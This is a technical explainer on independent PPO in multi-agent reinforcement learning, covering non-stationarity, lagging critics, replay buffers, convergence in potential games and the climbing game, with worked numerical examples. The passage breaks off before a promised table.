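# Independent PPO in multi-agent settings: how agents that learn separately affect one another

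## What is independent PPO, and what does each agent compute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for doing this with neural networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it for a single learning agent in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

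Independent PPO (IPPO) is the most direct way to use PPO when several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent runs PPO on its own experience and treats all the other agents, whether partners or rivals, as part of the environment. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's effective environment keeps changing, a problem called non-stationarity. IPPO does not explicitly correct for this.

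### Several agents in one environment

The usual formal model is the partially observable stochastic game. At each time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. Agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_{i,t}$, which normally reveals only part of that state, and picks an action $a_{i,t}$. The actions of all $N$ agents form the joint action $(a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{N,t})$. The state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward $r_{i,t}$, so an agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own.

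A multi-agent environment is cooperative, strictly competitive or mixed-motive, depending on its rewards. In a cooperative environment, all agents receive a common reward. A common example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each learning agent controls one unit and the team fights units run by the game's built-in AI. In a strictly competitive environment, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. In a mixed-motive environment, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

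A trading desk makes a good example of the mixed case. A market maker is a trader who continually quotes a price to buy and a price to sell, and earns the gap between them. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, splits this job between two learning agents. The quoter posts the prices and receives the gap earned on each trade. The risk manager receives the later gains or losses on whatever position those trades leave behind, minus the cost of closing it. A quoter that trades with anybody, including better-informed traders, does well at the risk manager's expense, although the two work for the same desk. Lejmi can tune the conflict with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

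$$r_i = (1-w)\,\tilde r_i + w\,\frac{D}{2}$$

Here $\tilde r_i$ is the agent's own part of the profit and $D$ is the desk's total. Each agent is rewarded only for its own part when $w=0$, while both receive the same reward when $w=1$, so the game is then fully cooperative.

### PPO for one agent

PPO trains two functions, usually both neural networks. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after observation $o$. The critic $V_\phi(o)$ predicts the return, which is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Only the policy chooses actions, so the critic can be discarded after training.

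Training begins with a batch of experience. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, often in many copies of the environment at once, and the program stores the observations, actions and rewards. (Schulman and colleagues call these parallel copies "actors". They are not separate agents in the multi-agent sense: all of them run one policy, and they never meet.)

The next job is to work out which actions were better than expected. The advantage of an action is the return that follows it minus the return the policy would have got on average from the same point. Nobody knows this quantity exactly, so PPO normally estimates it with generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The building block is the critic's one-step error:

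$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(o_{t+1}) - V_\phi(o_t)$$

If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate adds up these errors from time $t$ onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

In practice the sum stops at the end of the collected segment. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is just the first error, which has little noise but is biased if the critic is inaccurate. With $\lambda=1$ the sum equals the discounted rewards received minus $V_\phi(o_t)$. An inaccurate critic can't bias this estimate, but it is noisy because it includes every later reward, discounted only by $\gamma$. With the common settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, an error ten steps after the action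 has about 54% of the weight of an immediate one, and an error fifty steps later has about 5%.

An ordinary policy-gradient method would now take one gradient step, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the others, and then discard the batch. PPO reuses the batch for several steps. After the first of these the policy is no longer the one that collected the data, so PPO keeps track of the difference through the probability ratio:

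$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Maximising $\rho_t \hat A_t$ on its own would push it as far as the optimiser could take it, on the strength of one noisy batch. The clipped objective removes the incentive to do that:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

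The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ means the average over the batch, and $\epsilon$ is the clipping range.

To illustrate the minimum, suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The ratio stays within the clipping range while the new probability is between 0.20 and 0.30. The table gives the value of this sample's term outside that range, first for an advantage of +2 and then for −2.

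| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | lowers the probability |

For the good action, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.30, so the sample no longer pushes it up. If other samples have lowered that probability to 0.15, the sample's gradient still raises it. For the bad action, the sample stops pushing the probability down once it falls below the lower limit, but still lowers it if other samples have raised it. Clipping therefore removes a sample's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction that the sample pushes it. The ratio can still leave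 the clipping range, because all samples update the same network weights and one sample can move another's ratio past the limit. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step, when every ratio equals 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping matters on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.76 with $\epsilon=0.1$, and 0.70 with $\epsilon=0.3$. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because one task went very badly. These are single-agent results, so they don't show what clipping does when other agents are changing too.

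Two further terms complete the objective. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target $\hat V_t$, for which one common choice is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random, so that it does not settle on one action before trying the others. With $H$ for entropy, PPO maximises

$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V_\phi(o_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big] + c_2\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t))\big]$$

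where $c_2$ is the entropy coefficient. Many implementations also clip the critic's updates in a similar way. One pass of gradient updates over the batch is an epoch. After a chosen number of epochs the program discards the batch, the new policy becomes the old one, and collection starts again.

### The same loop for N agents

In the fully separate form of IPPO, each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi_{\theta_i}$, critic $V_{\phi_i}$ and optimiser. One round of training goes as follows.

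1. All $N$ agents act together in the environment with their current policies. Agent $i$ stores only its own observations $o_{i,t}$, actions $a_{i,t}$ and rewards $r_{i,t}$.
2. Agent $i$ computes $\delta_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma V_{\phi_i}(o_{i,t+1}) - V_{\phi_i}(o_{i,t})$ and sums these errors into its advantage estimates $\hat A_{i,t}$.
3. Agent $i$ runs several epochs of gradient ascent on its own objective, in which the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ involves only its own policy:

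$$L_i(\theta_i,\phi_i) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A_{i,t}\big) - c_1\big(V_{\phi_i}(o_{i,t}) - \hat V_{i,t}\big)^2 + c_2 H\big(\pi_{\theta_i}(\cdot \mid o_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

4. All the updated policies go back into the environment at the same time, and the next round begins.

Agent $i$ computes this update without access to the full state $s_t$ or its co-players' observations, rewards, network weights or critic predictions. It learns of their actions only if its own observation reveals them. Its gradient is with respect to $\theta_i$ alone, so the update contains no term for how co-players will respond once agent $i$ has changed. Lejmi points out that the gradient is an approximation because the exact multi-agent version credits the joint action of all agents given their joint history, and no independent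 learner observes either.

One observation is often too little to act on, so implementations give each agent some memory of its own past. Lejmi uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode forward from step to step. Others input the last few observations together. Both methods let the agent use what it saw earlier, but it still lacks any information it never observed.

*Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO)*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning library skrl, describes an implementation in which the user supplies a policy, a critic and a memory for each agent by name. The user can also give each agent a different discount factor. The defaults are 8 epochs per batch, $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The entropy coefficient defaults to zero, so the exploration bonus is off unless the user turns it on.

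### Two choices that the name does not settle

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues gave IPPO its name in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), where they found that it could match or beat methods with centralised training on several SMAC maps. They called the method independent because the critic took only the agent's local observation as input. The agents still all used and updated one policy network and one critic network, and they all received the team's reward. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the broader idea to Ming Tan's 1993 comparison of independent and cooperative learners, and they note that IPPO without its clipping is a variant of an existing algorithm, independent actor-critic.

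The critic plays no part in choosing actions, so a designer can give it information that the agent will lack later on. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use the name MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) for PPO with local policies and a critic that receives information from the whole environment. They keep the name IPPO for the version in which the policy and critic both receive only local inputs. In the card game Hanabi, for example, each player can see everyone's cards except their own. An IPPO critic has to predict the score from that partial view, whereas the MAPPO critic in Yu and colleagues' experiments also received the player's own cards. In their football tasks, every agent's observation already described the complete state, so IPPO and MAPPO were the same algorithm.

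Whether agents share networks is a different choice. Under parameter sharing all agents use and update one policy network and one critic network, and the program pools their experience into one batch. This works most easily when the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. It does not force them to behave identically, since they observe different things, and the observation can include a number that identifies the agent. Either kind of critic can go with either arrangement:

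| | All agents share networks | Each agent has its own networks |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's input is local (IPPO) | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Lejmi; skrl |
| Critic's input covers the whole environment (MAPPO) | Yu and colleagues, main experiments | Yu and colleagues, comparison runs |

Papers that use the name IPPO differ in what the critic sees, whether agents share parameters, and how rewards are assigned. The skrl page cites the 2020 paper as its source, but the agents in that paper shared networks, while the library gives every agent its own critic. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) applies the name to agents with separate policies whose critics receive the global state, which in Yu and colleagues' terms is MAPPO without parameter sharing. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the more precise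 name IPPO-PS when the agents share parameters. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used a common reward, while each agent in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) learns from an individual one. An IPPO result is hard to interpret without knowing the critic's input, the parameter sharing and the reward. In particular, a good score from agents that shared one network is weak evidence about agents that learn separately.

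When all the agents share one network, each trains with copies of itself, which is self-play in the narrow sense. Researchers also use the term in evaluation, where a self-play score comes from testing an agent with the same co-players it trained with, whether or not they share weights. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends "self-play" to training agents one after another against a growing pool of earlier policies. An agent's co-players affect what it learns, and under parameter sharing they change exactly when it does.

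### Why train agents separately?

Separate learning is sometimes the closest match to the situation under study. Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2025) simulate the companies that build power plants in a simplified Italian electricity system in *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets*. Their training tests include sixteen agents: eight established companies that can invest in any technology, seven newcomers limited to one technology each, and one operator of hydroelectric reservoirs. Each agent has its own policy and critic and tries to maximise its own profit. It observes public facts, such as prices and the mix of plants in operation, and private facts about its own assets.

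They chose IPPO mostly because of limits on what each agent may know. Real generating companies are competitors, rules discourage or forbid them from sharing information and strategy, and some auction bids stay private permanently. A critic that took in everyone's information would also have to handle many agents, each with a large set of possible actions, and methods of that type commonly assume a shared reward, which rival firms do not have. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues also note that training whole populations of agents might give more robust results but needs far more computing power than most academic groups can get.

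*EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, adds a policymaker who runs auctions for renewable energy and storage, and uses the model to examine an Italian proposal to remove the carbon price from gas plants' bids. In the market design with the least support for green investment, the measure cut total system costs by about 12% over 2025–2040 and raised emissions by about 57%. These percentages result from the behaviour that separately learning companies arrived at, so they are only as reliable as the learning process.

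A similar case in finance involves agents with different roles instead of rival firms. Mohl and colleagues used a year of recorded orders, about 400 million, to train a market maker alongside an agent that must buy or sell a set quantity of shares at low cost. The two have different observations, actions and rewards, so sharing one network would require awkward padding. Each has its own weights and can learn about the other only through what it observes in the market. Lejmi, who built on the same software, considered a single central learner for the quoter and the risk manager. That learner would have to choose among every combination of the two agents' actions, and the risk manager alone has 21. Lejmi judged this intractable and accepted non-stationarity as one of the drawbacks of independence.

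Separate networks are realistic in that firms or roles hold different information, but using them is not evidence that real traders adapt to one another as agents do under simultaneous PPO updates. Lejmi warns against treating the agents' mutual adjustment during training as a faithful model of how a market adapts.

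## What does one agent experience while the others learn?

The environment an independent learner faces changes every time a co-player updates its policy, even though the rules of the game stay fixed.

### The environment that co-players create

Suppose two agents share a job. Agent 1 either commits to it or hedges, and its partner either cooperates or doesn't. Agent 1's reward depends on both choices:

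| | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 commits | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 hedges | 3 | 1 |

The episode lasts one step, and the job succeeds only if agent 1 commits and the partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, committing earns $4q$ on average and hedging earns $1+2q$. At $q=0.5$, both earn 2. At $q=0.9$, committing earns 3.6 and hedging earns 2.8. The chance that committing leads to success also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Agent 1's expected rewards and transition probabilities have both changed, even though the payoff table is the same.

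The same averaging works in any game. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that the co-players choose them. Agent $i$ then faces these rewards and transitions:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

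Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) used this average in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to write down one agent's learning problem in a cooperative game. It also holds when each agent has its own reward. While $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed, the two functions define an ordinary single-agent problem, but that problem changes when $\pi_{-i}$ changes.

When agents observe only part of the state, the meaning of an observation can also change. In Hanabi, a hint that used to mean "play this card" may mean "keep it" after the partner adopts another convention. In the partially observed version of the equation, Foerster and colleagues found the same averaging over co-players' actions, plus other terms that depend indirectly on the co-players' policies, which they considered intractable.

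The best policy can also change. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this "moving target problem" with rock-paper-scissors: when one player changes its mix of moves, the other player's best reply changes, even though the situation looks the same. An agent's expected return can also rise or fall while its own policy stays fixed (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025). Single-agent environments can change over time too, for example when a robot's parts wear out, but co-players change partly in response to what the agent itself does.

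### Separating an agent's own update from everyone else's

After a round of training, an agent finds itself in different situations for two reasons: it acts differently, and so do its co-players. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, call the first part of the change endogenous and the second part exogenous. The split comes from adding and subtracting one term in the change of the joint action probabilities:

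$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}\pi_{-i}^{\text{new}} - \pi_i^{\text{old}}\pi_{-i}^{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(\pi_i^{\text{new}}-\pi_i^{\text{old}})\,\pi_{-i}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{endogenous}} + \underbrace{\pi_i^{\text{new}}\,(\pi_{-i}^{\text{new}}-\pi_{-i}^{\text{old}})}_{\text{exogenous}}$$

Multiplying by the true transition probabilities and summing over actions gives the change in where the agent ends up. In the shared job, let agent 1's probability of committing rise from 0.5 to 0.6 while the partner's probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of success goes from 0.25 to 0.54, an increase of 0.29. The endogenous part is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ and the exogenous part is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. (The exact division depends on whose update comes first in the sum. With the partner's first, the parts are 0.09 and 0.20.)

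The single-agent theory behind PPO assumes that the exogenous part is zero. With several co-players, Sun and colleagues split this part again into one term per co-player, and use the split to derive an improvement bound that limits all the agents' updates together.

### One round of PPO against changing co-players

Agent $i$'s batch is a fair sample of the environment that all the agents' current policies create. All the agents then update at once, so agent $i$ learns to do better against the policies its co-players used in the batch, but faces their updated policies in the next round. What it learned still applies if those policies have changed little.

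The critic is further behind, because the program computes the advantages for a new batch with a critic last trained on earlier batches, when the co-players had earlier policies. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes such a critic as partly obsolete and biased towards the returns that earlier policies produced. A critic also lags in single-agent PPO, since the agent's own policy changes, but here every co-player adds to the lag. The critic's training targets usually include its own predictions, so old errors can carry over into new targets. Lyu and colleagues warn that these errors can compound and destabilise learning, depending on the learning rate and how sharply policies change.

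The shared job shows how this affects the advantages. Agent 1 commits half the time and hedges the other half. Its critic learned to predict 2.0 when the partner cooperated with probability 0.5. The partner now cooperates with probability 0.9, so the correct prediction would be 3.2.

| | Expected reward now | True advantage | Advantage with the lagging critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 3.6 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
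| Hedge | 2.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Hedging is now the worse action, but its estimated advantage is positive because the partner's improvement has raised the rewards for both actions above the critic's prediction. If the partner had become less cooperative instead, both advantage estimates would be too low.

A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 in one round is unrealistically large. If the partner's probability ratio stayed within a clipping range of 0.2, the rise would take at least four rounds. But a smaller change can also give an advantage the wrong sign. When the partner moves only to 0.6, the true advantage of hedging is -0.1, but a critic that still predicts 2.0 gives an estimate of +0.2. The sign is wrong whenever the critic's error shifts an advantage towards zero by more than the advantage's true size.

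In this example, the wrong sign does no harm on average over many samples. The critic's error adds 1.2 to both advantages, so committing keeps its lead of 0.8, and the two upward pushes partly cancel and leave a net push towards committing. In a small batch, uneven sampling can reverse that push. Suppose agent 1 meets this situation ten times and hedges in seven. If each action earns its average reward, the seven hedges contribute $7 \times 0.8 = 5.6$ towards hedging and the three commits contribute $3 \times 1.6 = 4.8$ towards committing, so the update favours the worse action. With an accurate critic, the update would have favoured committing whatever the mix. Seven or more hedges out of ten occur about 17% of the time.

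Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage before the update, which removes an error only if it is the same in every situation. Clipping also disturbs the cancellation, because the sign of an advantage determines which samples lose their gradient.

The critic's predictions about later situations can mislead the agent even with unlimited data. Suppose agent 1 first chooses between taking the job and leaving for a guaranteed reward of 2.5. The job is now worth 3.2, but the critic still values it at 2.0. With $\lambda=0$, the advantage estimate relies entirely on that prediction, and leaving looks better. With $\lambda=0.95$ and no discounting, the estimate for taking the job is $0.05 \times 2.0 + 0.95 \times 3.2 = 3.14$, so taking the job correctly looks better. If the reward arrived fifty steps after the choice instead of one, it would carry only about 8% of the weight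 in the estimate, and the critic's predictions along the way would carry the rest.

The last source of error is PPO's reuse of the batch. By the later epochs, agent $i$'s policy is no longer the one that collected the data, and its co-players' policies have moved on as well. The weight that would correct for both is the joint ratio:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{N}\rho_{j,t} = \rho_{i,t}\times\prod_{j\neq i}\rho_{j,t}$$

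IPPO uses only the first factor, $\rho_{i,t}$. In the shared job, the old batch contains equal numbers of cooperative and uncooperative partner actions, so committing appears to earn 2. Once the partner cooperates with probability 0.9, the cooperative cases should have weight $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and the others $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, which gives the correct value of 3.6. Agent 1 can't compute these weights because it doesn't know its partner's policy. Even if it could, they wouldn't always help, because the ratios multiply across co-players. With ten co-players, the missing factor is about 2.6 if every ratio is 1.1 and about 0.35 if every ratio is 0.9, so a few samples could dominate the batch.

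### Two difficulties that remain when co-players stop learning

Freezing the co-players' networks would end non-stationarity, but it would leave agent $i$ with two other problems that are easy to confuse with it.

Co-players' random choices add noise to an agent's rewards. A partner that always cooperates with probability 0.5 is stationary, but the reward for committing still jumps between 4 and 0. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance for games of this kind as $q(1-q)\Delta^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner cooperates and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. In this example, the variance is 4 at $q=0.5$ and 1.44 at $q=0.9$. The noise is greatest at $q=0.5$, where committing and hedging are equally good on average, so the agent has no difference between them to learn from.

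An agent that sees a few defections can't tell whether its partner is exploring or has changed its policy. Ganguly and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable, which is true for a handful of actions but too strong for a long record. Over 100 independent actions, the observed share of cooperation has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a lasting move from 0.5 to 0.6 starts to become detectable. Over 20 actions, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the same move would usually go undetected. Waiting for more data reduces the noise, but the partner may change again in the meantime.

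The local critic has to average over this noise. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a breakfast game in which one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3 and cereal with vodka earns 0. If the second agent picks at random, a local critic that scores actions receives targets of 3 and 0 for cereal and should settle on 1.5, which gives the policy a steady signal. PPO gets only part of this benefit because its critic predicts from the observation alone and its advantage includes the noisy reward actually received. More co-players also make the local critic's targets noisier, according to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

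The other problem is credit assignment, which arises when the whole team receives one reward. *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods* (Hu, Hu and Liao, 2022) describes two agents that are far apart. When the second earns a reward, both receive the same positive advantage, so the first becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. With unlimited data, these accidental changes would average out to zero.

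Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared training with individual rewards to training with the team's total reward in a two-player version of the video game Space Invaders. The team reward did not hurt the independent learners. But two agents shooting at the same aliens are an easy case, because each agent's own contribution is a smaller part of the total in a larger team.

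### Replay buffers keep co-players that no longer exist

IPPO discards each batch after one round of updates, whereas older independent learners often kept their data much longer. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns a value for every action and normally picks the highest-valued one. The deep-learning version, DQN, stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This is sound for a single agent because the environment still responds to an action as it did when the agent collected the data. With several learners, the buffer mixes experience of many past versions of the co-players, and the agent learns to respond to all of them at once.

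Foerster and colleagues measured the loss in performance in small StarCraft battles, three against three and five against five, with one learning agent per soldier. They compared ordinary replay with no replay and with two fixes. The first fix weights each stored sample by how likely the other agents' actions are under their current policies, relative to how likely they were when the sample was stored. IPPO lacks this correction. The second gives each network the training iteration and exploration rate from when the sample was stored, as a "fingerprint" of the sample's age.

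Agents without replay performed worst throughout, so stale data was better than too little variety. For networks without memory, the fingerprint improved results dramatically and the weighting only slightly. Recurrent networks gained less, and neither method helped them in the three-against-three battles. These networks could partly infer the age of the data on their own, since teammates that move at random probably come from early in training.

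Before these repairs, researchers had turned replay off or kept only recent experience, according to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). PPO comes close to the second solution because its data is never more than one round old. However, it needs fresh experience for every update, and its critic can still carry over errors from earlier rounds.

Training only on fresh data does not guarantee a better result. When Lee and colleagues had several algorithms play each other at the video game Pong, only independent DQN and a variant that models its opponent won more than half their games. Independent PPO, which kept no old data, was not among them. Lee and colleagues suggest that a good Pong player can play much the same way against any opponent, so data from games against old opponents does little harm. They used default settings without tuning, so the ranking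 is weak evidence about the algorithms in general.

### How large is the effect, and is it always harmful?

Few studies have measured non-stationarity directly, partly because it takes a lot of computation. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) notes that the computation needed to assess every agent's effect on every other grows multiplicatively with the number of agents, and derives a bound for groups of agents instead.

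On StarCraft maps with different team sizes, Sun and colleagues kept the clipping range at 0.1 and measured how far each agent's policy moved in the first round of updates, in total variation distance. The sum over all agents grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. This sum indicates how much outside change an agent could face, but not how much that change affects it, since a distant teammate may hardly matter to it.

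*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined how independently trained agents' behaviour changed over time in two games. After the initial period of rapid learning, a standard statistical test classed 95.7% of the behaviour records in a social dilemma as stationary, but only 56.8% of those in a coordination game. So agents in the social dilemma had mostly settled down, while many in the coordination game were still changing.

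The same study found that transfer entropy, which measures whether one agent's past behaviour helps to predict another's, can falsely indicate that agents influence each other. When the early training period was included, it indicated influence in practically every pair of agents that had never shared an environment, because both agents' behaviour was drifting at the same time. Keeping the exploration rate constant cut these false positives from 100% to 23.5%, so much of the drift came from the agents' falling exploration rates. PPO has no exploration schedule unless its user adds one, so the figures may not carry over to IPPO.

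Some researchers think a changing partner might keep an agent from becoming too specialised to one partner, much as noise in the training data can stop an image classifier from memorising its examples. Hu and colleagues tested a related idea by feeding random noise into the critics of IPPO agents. The win rate rose from 82% to 96% on one very hard StarCraft map and from 84% to 94% on another, with little or no gain on most of the rest. They tuned the noise for each map and took the scores for ordinary IPPO from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Their noise also differs from the changes in a learning partner because it has no direction, while co-players that learn together tend to drift towards one shared way of playing.

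*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) adds a small amount of experience with other partners to each agent's training data, to better prepare the agent for them in evaluation. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, kept IPPO agents more random during training, which greatly improved their cross-play scores in Hanabi. Both methods deliberately add variety, which ordinary IPPO supplies much less of because an agent meets a sequence of similar partners and never returns to the earlier ones.

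## Where does simultaneous policy-gradient learning end up?

Noisy samples and lagging critics disturb independent learners, but joint learning can go wrong even without them. To set these errors aside, suppose that every agent knows the exact gradient of its expected return, given the other agents' current policies. All agents simultaneously take a small step along their own gradients, then recompute them and repeat.

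Learning stops only at a rest point, where no agent's gradient changes its policy. The natural candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies (one per agent) in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent, and learners may circle around one or move away from it. The outcome depends mainly on how the agents' rewards are related.

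### Shared interests: learning climbs a common hill

The best convergence results are for potential games. In these games there is one function $\Phi$ of all the policies that tracks every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while its co-players stay the same, its return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does:

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

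When all agents receive a common reward, $\Phi$ is the team's return. A game with individual rewards can also have a potential, because each agent's return may differ from $\Phi$ by an amount that depends only on the other agents' policies. A high potential doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the prisoner's dilemma is a potential game and its potential is highest when both players defect.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) proves that independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, which extend potential games to many states.

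1. Agent $i$ can't influence the extra amount in its return, so the gradient of its return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$. Agents that each climb their own return are therefore doing ordinary gradient ascent on $\Phi$ together.
2. With small enough steps, every update raises $\Phi$ until its gradient has almost vanished.
3. While the co-players stay fixed, each agent has a single-agent problem. If its policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state, a policy that no small change can improve is also the best possible reply. A rest point of $\Phi$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

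The bound on the number of updates grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients, where $\epsilon$ is the most any agent could still gain by deviating. With gradients estimated from samples it grows like $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 64. The exact-gradient bound also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is ten billion at the common setting $\gamma=0.99$. For two agents with two actions each, the theorem's step size at the same $\gamma$ would be about $10^{-7}$. The theorem gives a reason why learning converges, but it can't be used to predict how long a training run will take.

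Looking at each state separately is not always enough to tell whether a game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, where agent A receives 2 per step in one state and agent B receives 2 per step in the other. Actions don't affect the immediate reward, so each state has a potential by itself. But the state changes whenever the agents choose different actions. In the state that rewards A, A wants to match B's action in order to stay, while B wants to mismatch A's in order to leave. The agents want different next states, and the game as a whole has no potential.

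Agents that learn simultaneously need to take small steps, even when they share the same reward. Suppose two agents are rewarded for choosing the same side, and one starts on the left and the other on the right. If both switch to their best reply at every update, they keep swapping sides and never match. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) avoids such cycles by moving each policy only part of the way towards the improved one.

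Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) studies softmax policies, which give each action a score and choose it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. PPO usually uses softmax policies when actions are discrete. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) studies games whose potential matches the agents' incentives only approximately, and it also covers agents that update at different times.

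### The climbing game: a poor place to stop

If a game has several equilibria, convergence to one of them is a weak guarantee. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces the climbing game to show how a team can miss the best equilibrium. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward in the table.

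| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's mean reward against a uniform partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| B's mean reward against a uniform partner | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), which earns 11. But when one agent starts out choosing at random, the other does better on average by avoiding that pair. Against a uniform partner, a0 loses 6.3 on average because the partner picks b1 a third of the time, while the safe action a2 earns 3.7. Agent B has a similar reason to prefer b2.

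The next table follows two softmax learners with exact gradients, starting from uniform policies and using a learning rate of 0.3.

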